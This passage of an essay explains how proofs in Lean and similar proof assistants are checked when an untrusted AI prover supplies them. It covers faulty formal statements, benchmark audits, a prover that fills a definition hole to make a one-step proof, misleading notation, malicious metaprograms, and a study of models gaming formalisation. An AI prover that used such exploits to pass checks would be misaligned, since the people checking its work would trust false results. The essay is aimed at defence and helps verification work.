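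Other faults come from Lean's rule that a function must return a value for every input of its type. Mathlib supplies a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Lean's subtraction and division on natural numbers also return only natural numbers.

| Expression | Value in Lean with mathlib |
|---|---|
| 5 / 0, for real numbers | 0 |
| the real square root of −1 | 0 |
| the real logarithm of 0 | 0 |
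| 2 − 3, for natural numbers | 0 |
| 1 / 2, for natural numbers | 0 |
| the inverse of a square matrix that has none | the zero matrix |

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, but they can change what a statement means. One problem in the collection by Ammanamanchi and colleagues is to find the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. With natural numbers, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, so the formal statement is false. The convention in the last row of the table also made a translated theorem false in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026). According to the theorem, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but does not contain the identity.

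Putting quantifiers in the wrong order changes a statement's meaning. In Lean, `∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m` means that every number has a larger one, while `∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m` means that one number is larger than all numbers, itself included. Real cases are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues quote a theorem with the condition that a function takes every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The translation required only that for every loop in the region, *some* shrinkable loop exists. It didn't mention where the function takes the original loop. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition excluded nothing.

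### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common these faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. The audit covered 13 versions, counting ports and corrected editions separately, with about 10,000 problems in total. They wrote checkers as Lean metaprograms that search each statement for risky patterns. When a checker finds a division, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and reports the division only if it can't. Other checkers search small values for a counterexample, try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or flag files that declare their own axioms.

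The checkers reported 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, since a statement may rule out a zero divisor in a way the checker cannot prove. On ProverBench, a language model that reread the warnings cut them from 427 to 277. For 398 findings, the machine could certify the fault, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398, apparently because its files declare 199 axioms, which are included in the total. Neither total gives an error rate, because the same faulty problem can appear in several versions and set off several checkers.

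The faults distorted scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that had certified faults and were unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. But on ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark can have a plausible overall score even when its problems are faulty.

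Machine certificates find only a small share of the faults in formal statements. The checkers certified five faults in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean with an AI grader and human review, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found 204 of them unfaithful. Of these, 104 were false. The other 100 were not false but did not say what the textbook said, so even a perfect search for disproofs would have missed them. In six other benchmarks, the same procedure found that between 4.8 and 60 percent of statements were unfaithful. The audit attributes this variation mainly to how carefully people had curated each benchmark.

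### Erdős problem 124

A formal statement can match a published question but differ from the one mathematicians care about. Paul Erdős, for example, sometimes stated problems unclearly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Problem 124 starts with different whole numbers d₁, d₂ and so on, all at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

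The answer may depend on whether 1 counts as a power. According to the website's entry, which Primereboot reproduces, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured in 1996 that the answer is yes even after excluding 1, or any fixed number of the lowest powers, provided the chosen numbers have no common factor. They need this condition because if all the chosen numbers were multiples of 3 and 1 were not allowed, every sum would be a multiple of 3. They proved the conjecture for 3, 4 and 7. Erdős posed the question again in 1997 without mentioning common factors, and it is unclear whether he meant to allow 1.

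In late November 2025 Alexeev ran Aristotle on a Lean version of the 1997 question with 1 allowed, and within hours it found a short proof that the answer is yes. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the Lean statement faithfully formalised a stronger version of the posted conjecture. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion, though nobody had noticed this until then.

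In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He added that this was the easier version, at about the level of a competition problem. The proof did not appear to apply to the harder version from 1996, he said, which remained open.

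Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this case a misformalisation. Bloom's account seems more accurate, since the Lean statement matched a question that Erdős had published, and the trouble was in the question itself. Google DeepMind now states the two versions separately in Formal Conjectures. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives 728, rather than 124, as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own.

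A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is a good reason to reread the statement. Aristotle's work on the Erdős problems exposed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in problem 480.

Whoever publishes a result can help by saying which version they proved. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A Lean project on Reservoir, Lean's package index, proves that his limit of n^(1 + C/log log n) fails for every constant C. According to its description, this is weaker than proving that the number of pairs can exceed the limit by a fixed power of n, which is the version in another Lean benchmark.

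### When the prover supplies part of the statement

In some problems, the prover must find something, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer. The judge can't write the complete statement in advance, so he leaves a definition for the prover to fill in, which Lean users call a *definition hole*. Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for checking an untrusted proof against the judge's statement, allows such holes, but Reservoir's *Comparator* warns that a prover can exploit many of them.

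Comparator's documentation uses the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, as an example. The judge wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, so he leaves open a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and asks for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when `ChallengeSolution` does. He expects the prover to fill in "true" or "false". But the prover can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which reduces the theorem to the statement that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. The proof takes one step and passes all of Comparator's checks, including the check that the filled definition has the right name and type. The documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a person, for every solution with a definition hole.

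Some holes are harmless. In another example from the documentation, the prover must supply a number called `large` and prove that it is greater than 37. The prover may choose 38, which is acceptable because the theorem states everything the judge wanted from the number. But if the judge asks for the value of f(4, 1981), the prover can fill the hole with the expression "f(4, 1981)", so he has to read what it submits and decide whether it counts as an answer. For yes-or-no questions, he can avoid the hole by asking for a proof of either the statement or its negation, as Epoch AI does.

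### What the judge reads on the screen

Prompted by Pollack's warning about the software that prints formulas, Freek Wiedijk used the name *Pollack-inconsistency* for a proof assistant's failure to correctly read back the formulas it prints. A proof assistant with this fault might display a harmless theorem as a false one, such as 0 = 1, even though its kernel has accepted nothing false. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants of the time had the fault. He also proposed a small change to the printing code that makes the program read back its own output and print a more explicit version if the result differs from the original.

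A prover that supplies its own notation can cause the same confusion on purpose, because notation determines how a formula looks. The judge avoids most of this risk by reading his own file, which imports nothing from the prover. He can also tell Lean to display the full term without notation.

The judge's own text can also mislead him, because Lean's elaborator fills in what he left out. If he writes `1/2 < n/9` without giving a type, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds both fractions down. The smallest n that satisfies the inequality is then 9 instead of 5. Lean can also treat a mistyped name as a new variable and compile the file without an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off so that the typo stops the file from compiling.

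### Can a weaker model do the reading?

All this reading is slow, so a judge may want to delegate it to an AI system he trusts, which will probably be weaker than the prover. Research on automatic formalisation, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language, gives some idea of how well that would work.

Zhang and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search mathlib and use Lean's error messages to repair its work. Lean compiled 87.2 percent of the translations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the translations for faithfulness, and only 57.7 percent of the 227 both compiled and got high marks from both models. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the grading, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful. So at least 27 percent of the translations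 that compiled were unfaithful to the textbook. Lean's error messages were the main reason so many translations compiled, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled because of them failed the grading.

The graders' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations, but most reviewers considered 13 of the 67 rejected translations faithful. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, its rejections were almost useless. It accepted 83 percent of the statements for each model and rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and classified only four as translation errors. This review was not independent, since Opus was examining its own work, and the procedure had missed about one error in six in earlier tests. However, in nine cases GPT-5.2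 graded two translations differently although Lean proved them equivalent, and that evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. Let e be the share of a translator's compiled statements that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful statements that the grader accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

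e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If m and f are both 10 percent, this share is 79 percent for a translator with e = 30 percent, but only 8 percent for one with e = 1 percent. The share is lower in the second case because there are far fewer errors to find, although the grader is just as accurate.

A judge should worry more about unfaithful statements that the grader accepts. With the same figures, such statements make up about 4.5 percent of accepted statements for the weaker translator and about 0.1 percent for the stronger one. The drop is encouraging, but it assumes m stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did not review the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so nobody knows how many subtle errors it missed. Their translators were also trying to be faithful, whereas a deceptive prover would look for errors that the grader tends to miss.

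Pressure on the translator may also matter. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined 124 wrong answers that models had supported with compiled proofs. An AI grader judged the formalisation unfaithful in 17 of the 49 cases where the prompt nudged the model, and in 12 of the 75 cases under two other prompts.

A weaker model is more useful for finding faults in statements than for approving them. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning caught 91 percent of the known errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct, so someone has to go through many false ones.

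Stronger models find faults that people miss. After their human review, Browning and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the 50 statements, with a prompt that suggested testing special cases and looking for disproofs. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. It also found that in seven other papers the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One paper's upper bound contained the logarithm of a number that could be 1, which made the bound zero even though the bounded quantity was positive.

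The judge does not have to trust such an auditor when it reports a fault, because it can give him a special case to work out by hand or a disproof for the kernel to check. When it finds no fault, he has to rely on its report, which is weak evidence if the auditor is related to the prover.

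## How the kernel checks a proof

Once the judge has fixed the formal statement, the kernel checks whether the prover's term proves it. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel does this by type checking, which many compilers also use to reject programs that, for example, multiply a number by a word. The kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

### Propositions as types

Like Automath, Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. In Lean, `3 : ℕ` means that 3 is a natural number, and `h : p ∧ q` means that h is a proof of "p and q". Familiar parts of logic then turn into familiar parts of programming:

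- A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Lean writes `p → q` both for the implication and for the type of such functions.
- A proof of `p ∧ q` is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q.
- A proof of "for all n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n).

In a talk on Lean's type theory, Carneiro (2025) presents a core language with five kinds of expression: variables, functions, applications of a function to an argument, "for all" types, and universes, which are types of types. An ordinary proof relies mainly on two of the language's rules.

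- *Application.* If f has the type `∀ x : α, β` and a has the type α, then `f a` has the type β with a in place of x.
- *Function.* If e has the type β whenever x has the type α, then `fun x : α => e` has the type `∀ x : α, β`.

When x does not occur in β, `∀ x : α, β` is the same as `α → β`. The application rule then lets us infer `q` from `p → q` and `p`, which is modus ponens.

### Checking `and_flip`

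Here is the proof term for the theorem `and_flip`, that p and q together imply q and p. `And p q` is the core form of `p ∧ q`, and `@` means the term shows every argument, including those a user would leave out.

```lean
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The term uses three constants that the kernel has already accepted. Their types are the three rules for "and" from the beginning:

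```lean
And.intro : ∀ (a b : Prop), a → b → And a b
And.left  : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → a
And.right : ∀ (a b : Prop), And a b → b
```

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that its statement contains no free variables and that the statement is a type. It then infers the type of the proof term.

1. The term is a function of p. The kernel confirms that `Prop`, the type of propositions, is a type, and creates a fresh variable p of that type. It does the same for q.
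2. The third argument, h, should have the type `And p q`. The kernel looks up `And`, which takes two propositions and returns a proposition. Since p and q are propositions, `And p q` is one too, and the kernel creates a variable h of that type.
3. In the body, the kernel looks up `And.intro`. Its first two arguments must be propositions, and q and p are. Putting q for a and p for b leaves the type `q → p → And q p`, so the next two arguments must be a proof of q and a proof of p.
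4. The next argument is `@And.right p q h`. Putting p for a and q for b in the type of `And.right` gives `And p q → q`. Since h has the type `And p q`, the result has the type q, as required. The type `p → And q p` remains.
5. By the same reasoning, `@And.left p q h` has the type p. The whole body therefore has the type `And q p`.
6. The kernel closes the three functions again, starting with the innermost. The result is `∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p`.
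7. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

At each step the kernel needs only the current expression, the types of its variables and the list of earlier declarations. If the prover had put the two halves of h in the wrong order, step 4 would fail because the argument would have type p where the rule requires q. A research-level proof takes vastly more steps, but each is as simple as these unless the kernel has to compare types that look different.

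### When two expressions count as the same

In `and_flip`, every inferred type matched the required type symbol for symbol. Often the two are written differently and agree only after some computation. In Carneiro's example, a function that returns its argument unchanged is applied to a type τ. The resulting expression is written differently from τ but reduces to it in one step. He therefore adds a rule that if e has type α, and α and β are *definitionally equal*, then e also has type β. Two expressions are definitionally equal if the rules of computation, together with a few fixed equalities, make them equal.

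| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Apply a function | `(fun x => x + 1) 2` becomes `2 + 1` |
| Unfold a definition | `IsPowerful 72` becomes the condition on the prime factors of 72 |
| Run a recursive function one step | `a + succ n` becomes `succ (a + n)` |
| Ignore a redundant function | `fun x => f x` equals `f` |
| Ignore differences between proofs | any two proofs of the same proposition are equal |

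In the third row, `succ n` is the number after n. Lean defines addition by this equation and `a + 0 = a`, so the kernel can reduce 2 + 2 to 4. The proof of `2 + 2 = 4` is just `rfl`, which proves that anything equals itself. *Notes on Lean* points out that whether `rfl` works depends entirely on the kernel's definitional equality.

Definitional equality is much narrower than equality in mathematics. The kernel accepts `rfl` as a proof of `n + 0 = n` because the first equation in the definition of addition applies directly. It rejects `rfl` for `0 + n = n` because addition recurses on its second argument, and the kernel can't reduce `0 + n` unless n is given as 0 or a successor. The statement is true, but its proof needs induction.

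Definitions in a large library often rest on many layers of other definitions, so a kernel that compared two expressions by expanding both completely would rarely finish. Instead, Lean's kernel gives each definition a height based on the number of layers beneath it. If one expression starts with a definition of height 10 and the other with one of height 12, the kernel unfolds the higher one first, because the result may match the other expression. It also caches comparisons that failed.

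*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker for Lean, written in Lean, and calls the comparison of two expressions for equality the least "canonical" part of a type checker. In the worst case, this comparison takes a "galactically large" amount of computation, so a usable kernel has to rely on rules of thumb about what to unfold. With these rules, the kernel can fail to recognize that two expressions are equal. Abel and Coquand also showed that there are artificial terms on which the computation would never end. Lean4Lean gives up after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, a limit high enough to check all of mathlib.

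A failure of this kind makes the kernel reject a good proof, which is safe. Different checkers can therefore disagree without either being unsound. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, includes 30 corner cases for which it allows either verdict. However, Carneiro tuned his checker for real Lean projects, not for adversarial input, so a judge with an untrusted prover needs a time limit like the one Bauer suggested. The judge should reject any proof that exceeds it.

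### Universes

Types are expressions too, so they need types of their own. The type of ℕ is `Type`. If `Type` were its own type, one could derive a contradiction similar to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lean avoids this with an infinite series of universes. `Prop` is `Sort 0`, `Type` is `Sort 1`, and each `Sort n` has the type `Sort (n+1)`.

The kernel has to work out which universe each type belongs to. A function type normally belongs to the larger of the universes of its input and its output, but Carneiro shows why this rule doesn't work for propositions. In "every natural number is even or odd", the input type, ℕ, is in universe 1, and the output, "n is even or odd", is in universe 0. The rule would put the whole statement in universe 1, so it would no longer be a proposition. Lean therefore uses an operation called `imax`, which gives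 0 when the output is in universe 0 and the larger number otherwise. `imax` also keeps `and_flip` a proposition, although `and_flip` is about all propositions and `Prop` itself is in universe 1.

Universe levels can contain variables, so that a definition such as "list" can work in every universe. To compare two such levels, the kernel may have to check separately the cases where a variable is zero and where it is a successor. This algebra is small and self-contained, but an error in it could make the paradox possible again.

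### Inductive types

Nearly all other types in Lean are *inductive*. The user declares such a type by listing its constructors, the basic ways to make a member. ℕ has the constructors `zero` and `succ`, and `And` has only `And.intro`. The kernel uses the list to generate a *recursor*, a function for definitions by recursion and proofs by induction. The recursor for ℕ takes a proof of P(0) and a function that turns a proof of P(n) into a proof of P(n+1), and returns a proof of P(n) for every n.

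A careless type declaration could make the logic inconsistent, so the kernel checks each one before accepting it. Every constructor must return a member of the type being declared, its arguments must fit in the right universe, and the type must not occur in certain positions in those arguments. Without the last condition, we could declare a type called Bad whose only constructor takes a proof that Bad has no members. Any member of Bad would contain a proof that Bad has no members, which is a contradiction, so Bad has no members. But we can give this proof to the constructor to make a member of Bad. Anything could be proved from this contradiction, so the kernel must reject the declaration.

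Some declarations are harder to check, such as a type of expressions whose members can contain arrays of further expressions. Lean 4's kernel handles this by temporarily declaring a special type for "array of expressions" alongside the original one, checking the two together and then translating the result back. Lean 3 did this translation outside the kernel. The developers moved it inside to make it faster, so a judge now has to trust that code.

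Rocq's kernel has general pattern matching and recursive definitions instead of Lean's recursors. A recursive proof that never terminates could prove anything, so Rocq needs a *guard checker* to confirm that each recursive call works on a smaller argument. Carneiro notes that guard checking has been a source of soundness bugs. Lean's kernel doesn't need a guard checker, but it has to generate the recursors correctly, which is complicated for the types in the last paragraph.

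The rules used for `and_flip` are a small part of a kernel like Lean's. Much more of the kernel deals with definitional equality, universes and inductive types, or exists for speed. Lean 4's kernel added fast arithmetic on large numbers, built-in access to the fields of a structure and support for nested types. According to Carneiro, nobody had reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but these extensions introduced some.

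### The LCF architecture

HOL Light and Isabelle don't need proof terms. Their design goes back to Robin Milner, who found in 1972 that stored proofs quickly filled the memory of his system, Stanford LCF. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep only the theorems. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer erasing the earlier parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

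If the system discards the proof, something else has to guarantee that every theorem had one. Milner used the type system of ML, a programming language he developed for the purpose. The kernel defines an *abstract type* called `thm`. Other code can read and pass along values of this type, but only the kernel's functions can create them. Each of these functions implements an axiom or a rule of inference. A value of type `thm` must therefore have been derived from the axioms by the rules, however complicated the program that produced it.

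In HOL Light, a user could prove the flipped "and" as follows.

```ocaml
let h = ASSUME `p /\ q`;;
let th = CONJ (CONJUNCT2 h) (CONJUNCT1 h);;
DISCH `p /\ q` th;;
```

The first line produces the theorem that p ∧ q follows from the assumption p ∧ q. In the second line, `CONJUNCT2` and `CONJUNCT1` extract the two halves, and `CONJ` joins them in reverse order, giving q ∧ p under the same assumption. `DISCH` turns the assumption into the left side of an implication. The steps are almost the same as in Lean, but in HOL Light each one runs immediately and leaves only its result. Only `ASSUME` comes from the kernel; the other functions build their results from the kernel's more basic rules, so the user does not have to trust them.

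Isabelle adds another layer, which Paulson (2012) describes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*. Isabelle's abstract type holds theorems of a general framework with its own "implies" and "for all". Users state the rules of a particular logic, such as higher-order logic or set theory, as formulas in this framework, so the kernel needs no new code for each rule.

### Why a faulty tactic cannot create a theorem

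People usually work backwards from the goal, and tactics support this. In LCF, a tactic takes a goal and returns simpler goals together with a *validation*, a function that turns theorems for the simpler goals into a theorem for the original one. For the goal q ∧ p, a correct tactic returns the goals q and p, with `CONJ` as the validation.

Suppose the goal is q ∧ p, but a faulty tactic returns only the subgoal q. The user proves q and believes the proof is finished. But the validation receives only the theorem q, and the kernel has no rule that leads from q to q ∧ p, so the validation will fail or return some other theorem. As Paulson puts it, an invalid tactic "doesn't violate soundness, but it wastes your time!" Isabelle users can avoid this particular mistake because the system joins partial proofs directly and needs no validations.

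In Lean, the equivalent mistake produces a proof term with a missing or unsuitable part, and the kernel rejects the term at a step like step 4 above.

This protection has limits in both designs. Isabelle can accept theorems from *oracles*, trusted outside programs such as model checkers, and an error in an oracle can produce a false theorem. Isabelle tracks which theorems depend on an oracle, and ordinary proofs do not use oracles. Paulson's slides also mention `mk_thm`, a function that makes a theorem without proving it. The abstract type is also only as secure as the programming language, because a fault in the language's type system, or a feature for bypassing it, could allow code outside the kernel to forge a theorem.

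Lean's tactics run inside a larger program that also keeps the list of accepted declarations. Carneiro warns that a malicious or buggy metaprogram can add an entry to this list without sending it to the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* therefore applies its claim that nobody has to trust tactics only to proofs that the user exports and checks separately. Without that step, the user also trusts Lean's parser, its elaborator and whatever else ran in the same session.

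### Stored proofs compared with LCF

| | Stored proof terms | LCF architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Lean, Rocq | HOL Light, Isabelle |
| What the system normally keeps | the theorem and its proof term | the theorem |
| How to check it again | run a checker on the stored term | run the proof script again |
| Who can do so | anyone with any checker for the logic | anyone with the proof assistant and the script |
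| What a sceptic has to trust | his own checker and the logic | the existing kernel, its programming language and the logic |
| Main cost | memory and storage | running every tactic again |

Paulson regards independent checking as the main advantage of storing proofs. The main argument against storing them is the memory they need. Milner's group shared a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. In 2022 Paulson had 32 gigabytes, but he wrote that proofs had grown as fast as computers and could still exhaust the memory. The difference between the designs is also less strict than the table suggests, since an LCF system can optionally record its steps, as in the Flyspeck project.

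When the prover is an untrusted AI, how the judge rechecks a proof matters most. A proof script is a program, so rerunning it means running code that the prover wrote. A stored proof term is only data, and the judge can give it to a checker that runs none of the prover's code. Paulson considered suppliers who cheat, such as a contractor who cuts corners in verifying an operating system and tampers with the display of formulas to hide it, but he thought that guarding against this "smacks of paranoia". His advice was reasonable for people checking their own or their colleagues' mathematics, but it does not suit this judge.

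Paulson prefers to add a third safeguard, proof scripts that people can read. A sceptical mathematician may not care how a kernel works, but he can follow a clear argument. A readable script can also expose a wrong definition, because the error makes the proof take an unexpected course. Readable scripts help only as far as the judge can follow the proof.

### How large the kernels are

Lines of code roughly indicate how much a judge would have to read, but published counts cover different things.

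| Program | Size | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath verifier | 300 lines of Python | reads the file and checks that each step is a correct substitution into an earlier statement |
| HOL Light kernel | several hundred lines of OCaml | defines formulas, the type of theorems and the basic rules |
| nanoda | under 5,000 lines of Rust | checks exported Lean proofs, including definitional equality and inductive types |

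The Metamath verifier is so short partly because the proofs contain every step, which leaves it almost nothing to compute. Its line count also leaves out the axioms, which are in the file it reads. HOL Light's count leaves out the OCaml compiler, although the abstract type depends on it. An external checker such as nanoda needs a parser for the exported file and a printer to display the theorems, neither of which is strictly part of the kernel.

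The official Lean kernel, written in C++, does the same job as nanoda. Rocq's kernel implements a similar logic but also includes the guard checker. Lean's designers wanted simpler primitives partly because they had seen soundness bugs arise from the many interacting features of Rocq's kernel. Isabelle's kernel has general rules because it implements a framework for several logics. Isabelle and HOL Light both leave inductive types to code outside the kernel, which has to derive the types' properties from existing rules. This is a large part of why LCF-family kernels can stay small while offering users similar conveniences.

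A smaller kernel isn't automatically the better choice for the judge, who also has to consider whether other people have read it, whether it can check the given proof, and how long the check takes.

### What checking costs

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* measures how long various checkers take to check all of mathlib, exported as a 5.9-gigabyte file with 112.1 million lines. These are some of the results from November 2026.

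| Checker | Language | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| nano-lean, the fastest | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |

The site calculates the times by counting the processor instructions each checker executes and assuming six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. The official kernel's time corresponds to about 12 trillion instructions. The times don't account for checkers that spread their work over several processors. Using a single thread on a laptop, Carneiro measured about 45 minutes for the official kernel and 59 for Lean4Lean to check an earlier version of mathlib.

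A judge can recheck mathlib with both the official kernel and nanoda in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If he needs just one theorem, he can check only the parts of mathlib that its proof uses.

However, a file's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. The official kernel checks Lean's basic library, a file of 331.7 megabytes, in 66.9 seconds. One of the Arena's performance tests is only 1.2 megabytes but takes 35.5 seconds, about 150 times as long per megabyte. Checking time also depends heavily on the order in which a checker unfolds definitions. Another test, of 111 kilobytes, takes the official kernel 14 seconds and nano-lean about a thousandth of a second.

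### Proofs by computation

A small proof file can take a long time to check when it leaves a calculation to the kernel. Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,053 is prime. It is enough to show that none of the 88 numbers from 2 to 89 divides it, because 90 squared is larger than 8,053. A step-by-step proof would contain 88 small arguments.

Alternatively, he can write a function in Lean that tries all these divisors and returns `true` if none of them works. He then proves once, for every n greater than 1, that n is prime if the function returns `true` for n. For 8,053, he applies this theorem and gives `rfl` as the proof that the function returns `true`. By itself, `rfl` shows only that `true` equals `true`, so the kernel must check that the function applied to 8,053 is definitionally equal to `true`. The kernel does this by running the function, including all 88 divisions. This method is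 called *proof by reflection*. For a larger prime, the proof term stays about as short, but the kernel has more to compute.

With the textbook definition of numbers, this would be far too slow, since 8,053 would be 8,053 applications of `succ` to zero. Lean's kernel therefore stores numbers in the usual compact form and has 15 built-in functions for them, including multiplication and division. So the judge must also trust a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and must assume that each built-in function agrees with its definition in Lean. Lean4Lean tests part of this assumption. Before it uses its built-in addition, it checks that the definition in the file satisfies the two equations for addition. The official kernel doesn't check this and assumes that the user has Lean's standard definitions.

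Carneiro reports that proofs by reflection are fairly rare in Lean, partly because the kernel is not very efficient at running the computations they rely on. Lean can also hand a computation to its compiler and accept the result. This is much faster, but the judge then has to trust the compiler as well. Mathlib avoids this method entirely.

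## Which axioms and computations to allow

When the kernel accepts a proof, it has confirmed that the theorem follows from the axioms the proof uses. If one of those axioms is false, the theorem may be false too. Anyone who writes a Lean file can add an axiom in one line, as in this example from Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
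```

Lean accepts both lines. It requires only that an axiom be a well-formed statement, and it cannot check whether the statement is consistent with the other axioms. So the judge has to choose which axioms to permit and then find out which ones the proof uses.

### Listing a proof's axioms

The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used only in a lemma of a lemma. For `and_flip` the list is empty. For the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, Lean prints:

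```
'excluded_middle' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These three are Lean's standard axioms. Any other entry needs an explanation.

| Entry | What it means |
|---|---|
| `sorryAx` | part of the proof is unfinished |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or a name containing `native_decide` | compiled code settled a step |
| anything else | somebody declared an extra axiom |

Lean adds the axiom `sorryAx` when someone writes `sorry` or when a proof contains an error. This axiom can prove anything, so a theorem that depends on it is still unproved. The list of axioms doesn't show where the gap is, and the gap may be in a library several files away. Lean's editor gives no warning in that case. According to the Lean manual, the blue double check marks beside a proved theorem appear even when a lemma it depends on is unfinished.

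Rocq's command is `Print Assumptions`. According to a source code comment in Debian's *assumptions.mli*, the underlying function collects all the assumptions on which a term relies, together with their types. The command's output covers more than axioms. The printing code in OCaml's *coq-serapi* includes a line for when a user has switched on "type in type", which is as dangerous as a false axiom because it removes the universe restrictions that block Russell-style paradoxes. In Coq 8.8.1, the command sometimes listed axioms that a term did not use, which is a safer error than omitting axioms that it did use.

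A theorem with an empty axiom list still rests on assumptions. When Boldt (2025), in *What can we prove*, asked the Lean community which axioms the system uses, David Sampson replied that Lean's type system already contains much that other systems state as axioms. For example, Peano arithmetic has an axiom for the existence of 0, while Lean includes 0 in the definition of the natural numbers. The judge accepts these built-in principles when he accepts Lean's logic.

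If the file comes from an untrusted prover, its metaprograms could interfere with the command that lists the axioms a proof uses, so the judge should take the list from an exported proof.

### What the three standard axioms assert

`propext`, or propositional extensionality, states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other anywhere.

Given a type and a relation on it, Lean can form a new type called a quotient. The axiom `Quot.sound` makes related members of the original type equal in the quotient. For example, we can represent an integer by a pair of natural numbers (a, b), meaning a − b, and relate pairs with the same difference. The axiom then makes (2, 5) and (0, 3) the same integer, −3. Mathematicians build the integers and the real numbers, among other types, this way, according to teaching notes from Lean Forward, a research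 project on Lean.

`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns one, without any method for finding it. Lean's *Axioms and Computation*, a textbook chapter, calls this "entirely antithetical to a computational interpretation". A definition that depends on such a choice can't run as a program.

Excluded middle needs all three axioms. Its proof, known as Diaconescu's theorem, starts with any proposition p and forms two sets. U contains `true`, and also `false` if p holds. V contains `false`, and also `true` if p holds. Choice gives a member u of U and a member v of V. If u is `false` or v is `true`, then p holds, because those members are in the sets only if p holds. Otherwise, u is `true` and v is `false`. If p held, U and V would have the same members, so by the other two axioms they would be the same set, and choice would give the same member for both.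 Since u and v differ, p is false. In either case, p or its negation holds.

Most mathematicians accept all three axioms. Someone who wants a proof to provide an algorithm may want to exclude choice, but excluding it does little to make the logic safer. As the title of *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) states, a type theory like Lean's can prove that the set theory ZF is consistent with excluded middle as the only added axiom, so the type theory is already very strong without choice.

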